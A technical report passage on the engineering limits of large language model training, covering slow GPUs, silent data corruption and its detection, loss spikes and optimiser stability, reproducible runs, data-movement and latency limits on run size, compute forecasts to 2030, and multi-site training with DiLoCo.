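Slow steps were the largest named loss. Microsoft attributes them to checkpointing, network problems, memory pressure and changes in hardware health. Even rare delays matter at this scale. If each GPU has a chance p of being late, the chance that at least one of N GPUs delays the update is

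1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With p at 1 in 10,000, this is 56% for 8,192 GPUs and almost 100% for 100,000.

*Holmes*, a study of clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs, found that some updates took more than twice as long as normal, and that these slow updates prolonged training more than outright failures did. According to *GUARD*, standard hardware tests often miss the servers responsible, because the tests mainly check whether a server works correctly rather than how fast it runs.

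Meta finds slow GPUs by measuring how long each one spends in data exchanges. The slow GPU usually spends the least time, because it joins the exchange last and doesn't have to wait for the others. When a job hangs, a related tool traces which GPU the others are waiting for. Meta tested it by deliberately causing about 1,500 failures, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of cases.

### Silent data corruption

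Some faults neither stop nor slow the run. In silent data corruption, a chip produces a wrong number without reporting an error. If that number affects a gradient, the next gradient exchange spreads the corruption to every copy of the model.

Meta traced one case to 32 consecutive parameters in a single expert of a 2-trillion-parameter model. Their values had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Investigating such cases took between several hours and several days.

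*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement. Its software, Aegis, monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 corruption incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. Llama 3's training had six interruptions from corruption, or one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. Meta's later job had 37, or about one per 1.5 million, though that category also includes other numerical errors and all 37 came from seven servers.

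At these rates, MAI-Base-1, which used 4.2 million GPU-hours, would have had one to three incidents, and a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have one every 15 to 35 hours. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Google estimated one every week or two while training Gemini, but this can't be converted to a rate per chip-hour without the number of chips.

The true rates may be higher, since these figures include only detected corruption. Only 3 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so developers without similar monitoring probably miss most of theirs. But removing defective GPUs reduces the number of incidents. Aegis found 13 in the first half of the period and 5 in the second.

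### Why ordinary tests miss defective chips

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 GPUs that corrupted data in ByteDance's clusters. Standard stress tests miss more than 60% of such GPUs. Many defects appear only in certain operations, number formats or ranges of values. When the researchers repeated the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts.

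Testing before installation isn't enough either, because the defects develop with age. Tests before the GPUs entered service found only a quarter of them, while 40% appeared after about a year. The defective GPUs' temperatures, clock speeds and memory-error counts looked normal.

Aegis therefore checks calculations during training, using two main methods. The first is a checksum. If a chip multiplies matrices A and B to get C, then the sums of C's rows must satisfy

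C·1 = A·(B·1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The right-hand side multiplies a matrix by a single column instead of by another matrix, so for large matrices it takes a tiny fraction of the original arithmetic. If the two sides differ by more than rounding can explain, the chip has probably made an error.

The rounding error in 16-bit results is large enough to hide real errors. GPUs add up products in 32 bits before rounding the result to 16, so Aegis computes its sums from the 32-bit values. In tests with artificial errors, this detected nearly all errors of a size that the 16-bit version missed completely. The 16-bit version matched that detection rate only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger.

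The second method compares results that the chips already compute twice. When a healthy chip recomputes activations in the backward pass, they should match the originals exactly. This method and similar comparisons found 12 of the 18 incidents. To save time, Aegis applies checksums to only a sample of multiplications and confirms suspicious results when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Aegis slowed training by 0.86%.

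Neither method covers every operation. Other checks later found one more faulty GPU, which had made its error in a part of the model that Aegis doesn't monitor.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd (2026) introduced errors into the matrix multiplications of small models. Some errors behaved like harmless noise, while others made the loss jump briefly, permanently altered parameters or produced undefined values (NaN, "not a number"). Repeating the latest update after detecting a problem usually fixed it, but the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters. Tests on defective hardware in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* suggest that the damage from such errors also depends on how stable the training was beforehand.

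### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden rise in the training loss. It can happen even when the hardware works correctly, for example when an unusual batch produces a very large update. The model often recovers within a few updates, but sometimes the loss stays high or keeps rising. Developers can then return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches around the spike, as Google did repeatedly with its PaLM model in 2022.

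MAI-Base-1's loss spiked several times early in training but recovered quickly each time, and Microsoft did not skip batches or change any settings. The spikes mostly affected the loss on computer code and coincided with badly uneven routing.

The American company Arcee had no loss spikes in the final training run of Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) shows an unsmoothed loss curve over 17 trillion tokens. The router became unstable in the first attempts, and the team made several changes before the final run.

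One change concerned the biases that keep Trinity's experts evenly loaded. The standard method moves each bias by a fixed amount after every update, however small the imbalance, so the biases never settle. Arcee instead made the change depend on the size of the imbalance:

change in bias ∝ tanh(2 × (average load − expert's load) / average load)

The function tanh is nearly proportional to its input when the input is small and never exceeds 1. An expert with 10% too few tokens gets about a fifth of the maximum change, while one with twice the average load gets 96% of the maximum in the opposite direction. The team also averaged the changes over successive updates to reduce noise.

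Trinity's optimiser was Muon. AdamW scales the update of each parameter separately, while Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. If M is the matrix of running-average gradients, it can be written as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V contain directions and Σ says how strong the gradient is in each. Muon drops Σ and updates the weights by approximately UVᵀ, so that weak directions change as much as strong ones. Sirovatka and colleagues chose it because it learns more from each token than AdamW.

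Muon has a stability problem of its own, since attention scores tend to grow larger than with AdamW. These scores are products of two lists of numbers, the query q and the key k, each of length d:

score = q · k / √d

The model turns attention scores into weights with an exponential function, so when one score is far above the others, almost all the weight goes to a single token. Trinity prevents this with QK-norm, which rescales every query and key to a standard size. Apart from a learned scaling factor, this limits every score to at most √d, where d is the length of each query and key vector. MAI-Base-1 also uses QK-norm, with d = 128, so its limit is about 11.

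Moonshot solved the same problem differently in Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model of 2025. Its optimizer, a variant of Muon called MuonClip, shrinks the query and key weight matrices whenever an attention score exceeds 100. Moonshot reported no loss spikes over 15.5 trillion training tokens.

These results show that Muon can be stable in models of up to a trillion parameters, but they don't show that it is more stable than AdamW. Trinity and MAI-Base-1 also differ in size, data and routing, and Arcee made several changes at once. Meta trained Llama 3, a dense model without a router, with AdamW and had few spikes and didn't need to intervene.

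### Making a run exactly repeatable

Hardware faults can also cause loss spikes, and the loss curve alone doesn't show whether hardware caused a given spike. In one case at ByteDance, engineers restarted training ten times from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked at different points in at least six of the runs, while others went normally. The cause was a defective GPU. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they find a fault like this.

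Bitwise reproducibility makes the two easier to tell apart. Two runs with the same settings on the same hardware then produce exactly the same numbers, so any difference points to a fault. Training isn't normally reproducible in this way because GPUs usually add numbers in whatever order they become available, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. With three significant digits, for example, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because each addition rounds back down, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

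Microsoft had to fix several things to make its runs repeatable:

- the order of the training data, including batches that the software has loaded in advance
- the random-number generators, whose state each checkpoint has to include along with the history of the 8-bit scaling factors
- the order of additions on each GPU and in exchanges between GPUs
- the choice between experts with equal scores

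The guarantee holds only for one hardware layout, model configuration and software version. Zheng and colleagues found that moving a job from 64 to 128 healthy GPUs changed the loss more than a defective GPU did. Meta's method of continuing without a failed copy also makes a run harder to repeat exactly, because each update depends on which copies were working.

Reports differ on how much repeatable computation slows training. At Microsoft, slow repeatable attention code was a main bottleneck in an early version, and turning off additions in the network switches reduced speed further. Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance measured a difference of less than 0.01% in the time per update. ByteDance had written its own repeatable versions of many operations, so other developers should not expect to match that figure at first.

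In return, engineers can make checks that would otherwise be difficult. After a restart, Microsoft compares the loss on repeated steps with the original values to confirm that the run resumed correctly. It also runs standard test models after software changes and looks for any difference in the results.

ByteDance uses repeatable training to find defective GPUs. After a suspicious event, its software returns to the latest checkpoint and gives both halves of the cluster the same data. It compares short fingerprints of the results at the boundaries between pipeline stages, which slows the replay by only about 3%. Engineers can remove the group of GPUs whose results differ and resume training within an hour. The software then replays the same step on the suspect group and a healthy one to look for the first calculation that differs. Checking every operation makes a replay almost eight times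 slower, so ByteDance does it only for the small suspect group. Repeatable training reduced its debugging time by 70%.

An exact match shows that two runs performed the same calculation, which could also help outsiders check a developer's claims about a run. It doesn't prove that the calculation is right, since a software bug can produce the same wrong answer every time.

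## How large a single training run can get

Engineers can recover much of the time lost to failures and unstable training. To find what limits would remain if chips never failed, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the largest training run that could finish in three months if a developer kept adding chips. Its size is limited because chips must do the updates one after another, and must also work through the layers within each update in order.

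### A simplified network

The calculation replaces the real model with a stack of L identical blocks, each of which multiplies its input by two large matrices. It leaves out the vocabulary, the comparison of tokens in attention and the simple functions between matrices, because matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic. In the mixture-of-experts version, each token goes to exactly one expert, and every expert receives the same number of tokens. These simplifications make the results optimistic, so real runs would probably reach the limits sooner.

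This section assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found best for dense models. Training a dense model with N parameters then takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP. The examples below use the paper's typical values of 100 blocks and a batch of b = 4 million tokens.

### Why chips run short of work

Doubling the number of parameters quadruples the training compute, so finishing in three months takes four times as many chips. But each update involves only twice as much arithmetic, because the batch stays the same size. Each chip therefore does half as much arithmetic per update.

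To occupy all the chips, the developer has to cut the matrices into smaller pieces, which need more communication for each operation. Suppose that a server holds a w × w piece of both matrices in a block and processes n tokens at a time. The forward and backward passes take 12w²n operations. The server also takes part in four all-reduces of wn numbers each and receives about two numbers for each of them, or 8wn in total. Halving w cuts the arithmetic to a quarter but the traffic only to a half. The server can hide the traffic behind the arithmetic only if

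w ≥ 2/3 × arithmetic speed / link speed

where link speed is in numbers per second. For a server of eight H100s with 16-bit numbers and 50 gigabytes per second per GPU, w must be at least 27,000.

The number of tokens has a minimum too. For each group of tokens, a GPU has to read its running total of the gradients from memory and write it back. On an H100, this takes longer than the arithmetic if the group has fewer than about 600 tokens.

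These two minimums cap the number of servers that can work efficiently. One copy of the model can occupy N/(2w²) servers. If every block is its own pipeline stage, a copy needs about 2L groups of tokens to keep its pipeline full, so a batch can supply b/(2Ln) copies:

largest efficient number of servers = N/(2w²) × b/(2Ln)

A batch of 4 million tokens is enough for about 33 copies of the model. The cap on servers rises in proportion to the parameter count, N, while the number needed rises with N². The two are equal at about 12 trillion parameters. At that size, each copy occupies about 8,700 servers, and the whole run uses 2.3 million H100s at their full rated speed. The training compute is 120N², or 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

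Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also built a simulation that models several levels of memory and network and searches for the fastest layout. It puts the limit for H100s at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, defined as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. The paper's abstract rounds this to 10²⁸, while their Epoch AI blog post, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, gives 2 × 10²⁸. The older A100 can train slightly larger models efficiently, because its arithmetic is slower relative to its memory and links.

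A developer can go past this point, but utilisation falls. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, it typically falls with the third or fourth root of the number of GPUs. With the fourth root, 16 times as many GPUs would do 8 times as much useful work.

### The minimum duration

Latency is the delay that remains however little data a chip has to send or process. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100. They allow 9 microseconds in total for each multiplication and the data exchange that follows it.

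An update needs 4L multiplications in sequence, two per block in each direction. Training takes 20N/b updates, so

minimum duration = (20N/b) × 4L × delay

A dense model with a trillion parameters needs 5 million updates of at least 3.6 milliseconds each, so training takes at least about five hours, however many chips are used. At about 400 trillion parameters, the minimum reaches three months. Training a model of that size takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which the body of the paper and the blog post both give as the absolute limit for such hardware. The abstract rounds it to 10³¹.

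Delays start to reduce utilisation before that. A chip in a full pipeline processes about 2L groups of tokens per update, with six multiplications for each, so it incurs 12L delays instead of 4L. The largest model that can train efficiently in three months therefore has a third as many parameters and needs a ninth of the compute, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Current runs are far from this limit. For MAI-Base-1's 78 layers, the formula gives a minimum of 2.8 milliseconds per update, while the actual updates took about seven seconds. Real layers involve more steps than the simplified blocks, but even with ten times as many, the minimum would be less than half a percent of the actual time.

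### What moves the limits

The formulas are very sensitive to some of their inputs:

| Change | Largest efficient run (2 × 10²⁸) | Largest possible run (2 × 10³¹) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch twice as large | 4 times larger | 4 times larger |
| Half as many layers | 4 times larger | 4 times larger |
| Training time twice as long | 4 times larger | 4 times larger |
| Links twice as fast | up to 16 times larger | no change |
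| Delays half as long | little change by itself | 4 times larger |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore treat their closed-form results as accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

**Batch size.** The most uncertain input is how large a batch can usefully be. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all text, and larger batches make it less noisy. McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a simple formula in 2018:

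improvement per update = greatest possible improvement / (1 + B/b)

Here B is the critical batch size, at which each update achieves half of the greatest possible improvement. If the batch is much smaller than B, doubling it nearly halves the number of updates needed. If it is ten times B, doubling it saves only about 5% of the updates and uses almost twice as many tokens.

B rises as the model improves, because the remaining errors are subtler and take more text to detect. How fast it rises makes an enormous difference. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. DeepSeek's researchers reported something close to the cube root in 2024, which would move the fall in utilisation from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The authors call this rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models trained on more tokens than the Chinchilla ratio. Shortly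 before the blog post appeared, Zhang and colleagues published another estimate, in which the critical batch size depends on the number of training tokens D:

B = 17.75 × D^0.47

With this rule, Epoch AI puts the fall in utilisation at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

Developers already use batches far larger than 4 million tokens. Llama 3 405B used batches of about 17 million, and MAI-Base-1 used 134 million. For MAI-Base-1's 30 trillion training tokens, the formula from Zhang and colleagues gives a critical batch size of 38 million, so Microsoft's batch was 3.5 times as large. This suggests that 4 million is too low for a model of this size, but it doesn't show that the formula is wrong, since a developer may accept some wasted tokens to keep more GPUs busy. With Llama 3's batch and depth, the limit on efficient runs would rise to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

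Mixtures of experts can lower the limit because each expert receives only part of the batch. In the formula, the limit falls in proportion to the ratio of total to active parameters, unless developers can also use larger batches. MAI-Base-1's batch size and depth would raise the limit about 1,850-fold, but its 28 to 1 ratio of total to active parameters would then lower it 28-fold, to roughly 10³⁰ FLOP.

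**Depth.** Wide, shallow models are easier to divide among chips than narrow, deep ones. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a rule to the models in the Chinchilla study, in which the number of layers grows with the 0.27th power of the number of parameters. The rule gives 120 layers for a model with 405 billion parameters, close to Llama 3's 126. However, it only describes the depths developers chose. The Chinchilla researchers didn't test whether those depths were best, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much worse a shallower model would be. In their baseline, batch size and depth grow at similar rates, so their effects roughly cancel out.

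Faster links alone could extend efficient training to about 10³⁰ FLOP, where delays (latency) become the main obstacle. If all H100s could communicate at the speed of the links inside a server, and all delays were a tenth as long, the limit would be about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. The paper describes this combination as perhaps unrealistically optimistic. The accompanying blog post adds that latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant measure of hardware performance.

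Scale-up domains have grown since the paper came out, from the eight GPUs in its baseline to 72 in a GB200 rack. Repeating the calculation for efficient runs, with a rack in place of a server, gives about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP if each GPU can exchange 50 gigabytes per second with other racks, and about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP at 100 gigabytes per second. This is only a rough extrapolation, but it shows that 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is out of date as a limit for the newest hardware. The absolute limit doesn't change, because it depends on delays rather than bandwidth.

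### Evidence from real networks

The theoretical limits assume that every chip and link works at a constant speed. In *When Scaling Fails*, Gopalan and Ali (2026) measured performance when speeds vary by training the same model on 4 to 64 servers, using only data parallelism. Throughput was 88% of the ideal on 16 servers but only 50% on 64, so 64 servers did 8 times as much work as 4. The variation in time per update rose from 2% to 22%.

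The study attributes the loss mainly to servers waiting for the slowest one, and to traffic collecting on particular links even when the network as a whole had spare capacity. Holding back GPUs that finished early made updates more regular and raised throughput by 11% on 64 servers. But the study doesn't name the model, the GPUs or the network equipment, so the results are hard to apply to other clusters. By contrast, when Meta doubled its Llama 3 cluster to 16,384 GPUs, MFU fell by only two percentage points. Such losses can therefore appear on small clusters, but good engineering can avoid most of them on much larger ones.

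In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (October 2026), Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues separate the effects of bandwidth and latency. They recorded every exchange and calculation in real training steps, then computed how long the same steps would take on other networks. For Grok-1, a 314-billion-parameter mixture of experts from xAI, the computed time for 4,096 GPUs was within 10% of the time measured on the real cluster.

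The two training workloads behaved differently:

| Change to the network | Llama 70B on 128 GPUs | Grok-1 on 4,096 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Latency within the usual data-centre range (1 to 50 microseconds) | almost no effect | almost no effect |
| Higher latency | training slows above about 100 microseconds | training slows above about 50 microseconds |
| Lower bandwidth | large effect: almost 30 times slower at 20 gigabits per second | almost no effect |

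For Llama, raising bandwidth from 100 to 200 gigabits per second roughly halved the time per step, while going beyond 800 reduced it little further. This agrees with Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's expectation that bandwidth usually becomes a problem before latency. Grok-1 is a partial exception because computation took up most of its time, so extra bandwidth did not help.

Grok-1 also shows that latency matters more as a job grows. Raising latency from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond changed the time per step by less than 0.3% on 16 GPUs, but increased it from about 11 to 31 seconds on 4,096. The longest chain of dependent messages in a step was about 22,500 messages long, because the data travelled around rings that passed through many servers. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume instead that the delay of an exchange doesn't grow with the number of chips. That requires a different network or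 communication method, so very large runs that use today's ring exchanges would reach the latency limit sooner.

These results are lower bounds on the training time. Bonato and colleagues leave out congestion and keep GPU speed fixed, although faster GPUs would have less computation time to overlap with communication. They also don't let the software switch to a better communication method when the network changes.

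### The largest runs of 2026

The largest estimated runs are still more than ten times smaller than the original limit on efficient training:

| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Share of 2 × 10²⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-1, main phase | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.03% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 4.7% |
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic), informal estimate | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 6.5% |

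The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra come from Epoch AI. The estimate for Mythos 5 is much less certain and comes from a forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026). A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* shows how to make such an estimate. It assumes that Anthropic used 300 megawatts of computing capacity, equivalent to about 200,000 H100s, for three months at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. Each input is a guess about what a company of Anthropic's size could have used.

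The figure for GPT-6 Astra may also overstate how close OpenAI is to the limit. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* says that Epoch's totals include training done after pre-training. Much of this may be reinforcement learning, in which many copies of a model generate text separately and need less communication. The limits apply to a single synchronised run, and the pre-training run alone may have used well below 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

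According to Our World in Data, the training compute of notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in late 2028, about two years after GPT-6 Astra. Nesov also expects a run of that size in 2028. The 2024 blog post estimated that it was about three years away, but its own figures (a largest run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and growth of four to five times a year) imply about four years, which also gives late 2028.

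A single site could soon have enough chips for such a run. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the site could perform 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in four or five months if its chips worked as efficiently on one run as on 225 separate ones, which the data-movement limit may prevent.

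### How long a run is worth continuing

Developers can also train for longer. Epoch AI found that training times for 38 leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs contributed roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Training times can't keep growing indefinitely, because a long run commits the developer to the chips and methods available when it started.

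Epoch estimates that better algorithms make the same compute three times as productive each year, and that the price-performance of hardware improves 1.35-fold. A developer who waits a year can therefore get about four times as much from each dollar of computing. If a run of t years has to finish by a fixed date, its value is proportional to

t × 4.05^(−t)

A longer training run does more computing, but it has to start earlier and so misses more progress. The best length is 1/ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch's median estimate (90% interval 6.1 to 14.2 months). If the trend since 2020 continues, the longest runs would reach this length in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

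The limit is gradual. By the same formula, a three-month run achieves about two-thirds of the maximum value and a twelve-month run achieves 94%, but a two-year run achieves less than a three-month one. Nine months is three times the duration that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume, so it would raise both of their limits ninefold, to about 2 × 10²⁹ and 2 × 10³² FLOP. Once runs stop getting longer, developers must add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate, which brings the data-movement limit closer.

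### Epoch's forecast for 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, assuming that training takes two to nine months:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
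| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch expected power to limit training runs first, followed by chips, with latency a much more distant limit. It forecast what would be technically possible, not whether any company would pay for it.

Training compute has grown unevenly since then. OpenAI used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it could improve the model faster by doing more post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* predicted that GPT-6 would probably exceed both, and the estimate for GPT-6 Astra fits that prediction. The estimate is also slightly higher than it would be if training compute had grown fourfold each year from the largest known run of late 2024.

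The compute used in the largest training run would have to grow about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-6 Astra's level to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. At the historical rate of 4.3-fold a year, it would get there in the first half of 2030. But the supply of chips may not keep up. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from October 2026, show that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute grew at that rate, the largest run would not reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP until 2032.

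Developers could stay on the faster path for a while by devoting a larger share of their chips to one run. Nesov projects a run of 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2031, which falls between the two. He also expects a shortage of training text, which would lead developers to build larger models and train them on fewer tokens per parameter than would otherwise be best. Such a run would need fewer updates for the same compute, and so have fewer delays, but Epoch points out that each operation would improve the model less.

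## Training across several sites

MAI-Base-1 was trained at a single site, but the largest runs may soon need more electricity than one site can get. Epoch AI expects them to reach this limit before any other. How a developer can train across several sites depends on the links between them. A company can join its own data centres with dedicated fibre and train on them almost as if they were one cluster. Over slower links, each site can train its own copy of the model and exchange results only occasionally. Volunteers and small providers can train together over the internet, but they have to compress the data they send much more heavily.

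### Linked company data centres

A cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s needs about 150 megawatts, and the cooling system has to remove almost all of that as heat. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that these constraints are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond a single data centre, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect data centres across regions. The industry calls this "scale-across" networking, as opposed to the links inside a rack (scale-up) and inside a data centre (scale-out). Meta presented equipment for all three in October 2026, as described in *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026).

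The same month, the cloud company WhiteFiber launched a system that links two data centres 83 kilometres apart over 12 dedicated strands of dark fibre (fibre leased without any equipment attached). *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) presents the system as a response to limits on power, land and permits for new sites. WEKA, one of the suppliers, gives the capacity as 136 terabits per second and the round-trip delay as 0.9 milliseconds in *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026). Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in glass, so the round trip takes at least 0.83 milliseconds, and better equipment could hardly shorten the delay.

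These are a vendor's figures for the link, not measurements of training speed, but they suggest that data parallelism would work well. If Microsoft had split the MAI-Base-1 cluster between two such sites, each site could have added up its own gradients and sent the other only the total. With 32-bit values, that total is 3.8 terabytes, which would take about 0.23 seconds to send at the link's full capacity, while a whole update took about seven seconds.

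Delay is more of a problem than bandwidth. Grok-1's computed time per step nearly tripled when every message took a millisecond, but if each site adds up its own gradients first, few messages have to cross the long link one after another. Tensor and expert parallelism need too many exchanges per update to run across that link, so they have to stay within one site.

Google and OpenAI have both said they trained a single model across several data centres. Google's technical report on the first Gemini models, from December 2023, describes training the largest of them on groups of TPUs in multiple data centres, with data parallelism between the groups and model parallelism inside them. The groups updated the model in step. Google described a similar arrangement for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5, also in 2025, it said it had pre-trained the model in several data centres at once.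 Neither company said how far apart the data centres were, so they may have been close together.

### Exchanging weights less often

Most sites have much slower links. A trillion weights at 2 bytes each come to 16 trillion bits, which take 27 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second and 16 seconds at 1 terabit per second. The main phase of MAI-Base-1's training had 224,000 updates and took about 18 days of computation. The table shows the total transfer time if two sites had sent each other a trillion weights at every update, with both sending at the same time.

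| Link | One exchange | Every update | Every 30 updates | Every 500 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 27 minutes | 11 years | 138 days | 8 days |
| 1 Tb/s | 16 seconds | 41 days | 33 hours | 2 hours |
| 136 Tb/s | 0.12 seconds | 7 hours | 15 minutes | under a minute |

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes infrequent exchanges possible. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) set it out in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. Each of M sites starts from the same weights θ and trains its own copy for H steps on different data, usually with AdamW. Site m ends up with the weights θₘ. The sites then average their changes:

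Δₘ = θ − θₘ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

A second, outer optimiser treats this average as if it were a gradient:

u ← μu + Δ

θ ← θ − η(Δ + μu)

Here, u is a running total of past changes, μ is usually 0.9, and η is the outer learning rate. All sites continue from the new θ but keep their own AdamW averages. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the rule would just average the sites' weights, which gives noticeably worse models. Charles and colleagues point out that Δ generally isn't the gradient of any function, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

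DiLoCo divides the total traffic by H, but the sites still have to send everything at once at the end of each round. Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, splits the weights into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. With 24 fragments and one fragment exchanged per update, two sites training a trillion-parameter model at MAI-Base-1's pace would need about 95 gigabits per second in each direction, compared with 2.3 terabits per second if they exchanged all the weights after every update. Streaming DiLoCo also reduces each value to 4 bits, which would lower the requirement to about 24 gigabits per second.

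In *A Link Budget for Learning*, Reddy (2026) used a simulated fibre link to test how few bits per value are enough for training. On a model with only 22,000 parameters, sending 5 bits per value raised the final loss by 0.4%, 4 bits by 1.8% and 3 bits by 5.2%. Over 1,000 kilometres, one wavelength of light could carry a trillion values in about 6 seconds at 5 bits each, compared with 19 seconds at 16 bits.

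Small errors can also build up. In a longer simulation with 4-bit values, the sites' copies gradually drifted from the central one, and the final loss was 86% higher than with a perfect link. The increase disappeared when the central computer applied the same rounded update to its own copy. Errors in the scaling factors shared by groups of values were far more damaging. In a test with a 70-million-parameter language model, an error in one in a million of the scaling factors' bits ended the run. Reddy did not test a language model late in training, when it may need more exact updates.

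### What infrequent exchange costs in quality

Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism in models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, after tuning both methods. With an exchange every 30 steps, the final loss differed as follows:

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
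| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The loss rises with the number of model copies, but it rises less for larger models. DiLoCo also did better than data parallelism in training models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, while reducing total communication more than 100-fold. Part of that reduction probably comes from larger batches, which DiLoCo tolerates better and which require fewer updates.

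DiLoCo's advantage comes from its outer optimiser rather than from splitting up the training, as the column for a single copy shows. With one copy there is nothing to exchange, but the outer optimiser still improves the model, so a developer with one large cluster could use it too. Compared with single-copy DiLoCo, eight copies raise the loss by about 1.5% at 2.4 billion parameters. This is not negligible, since a difference of about one percentage point in Nvidia's tests of 4-bit formats took 36% more tokens to make up.

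More local steps also tend to hurt. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) gives the perplexity of a small language model, which is the exponential of its loss, so lower is better:

| Steps between exchanges | Perplexity, 2 workers | Traffic, 2 workers | Perplexity, 4 workers | Traffic, 4 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (data parallelism) | 34.13 | 200,000 GB | 34.12 | 300,000 GB |
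| 128 | 35.35 | 94 GB | 33.33 | 141 GB |
| 512 | 36.37 | 23.6 GB | 35.99 | 35.5 GB |

Exchanging updates every 512 steps raised loss by between 1.5 and 2%. The result for 128 steps was mixed, with loss about 1% higher for two workers but slightly lower for four. The traffic figures for data parallelism look too high for a fair comparison. An exchange every 128 steps should reduce traffic about 128-fold, but the reported reduction is 2,000-fold, so the baseline probably exchanged gradients several times per update. Going from 128 to 512 steps reduces traffic fourfold, as expected.

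None of these models is close to a trillion parameters. *DiLoCoX* (2025) presents a version for models above 100 billion parameters on slow networks, but the most careful comparisons with data parallelism stop at about 10 billion. The trend in Charles and colleagues' results is encouraging for larger models, but extrapolating it a hundredfold, to a trillion parameters, is a guess.

### Sites that fail or run at different speeds

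In the original DiLoCo, every site has to wait for the slowest one at each exchange. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, removed this requirement. Their groups of chips, called learners, never wait for each other. A central program collects fragments of the weights from the learners that are ready, applies the outer optimiser and sends the new fragments back. It gives each learner a weight of

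tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

so that a learner counts for more if it has processed more data, and also if it used larger batches.

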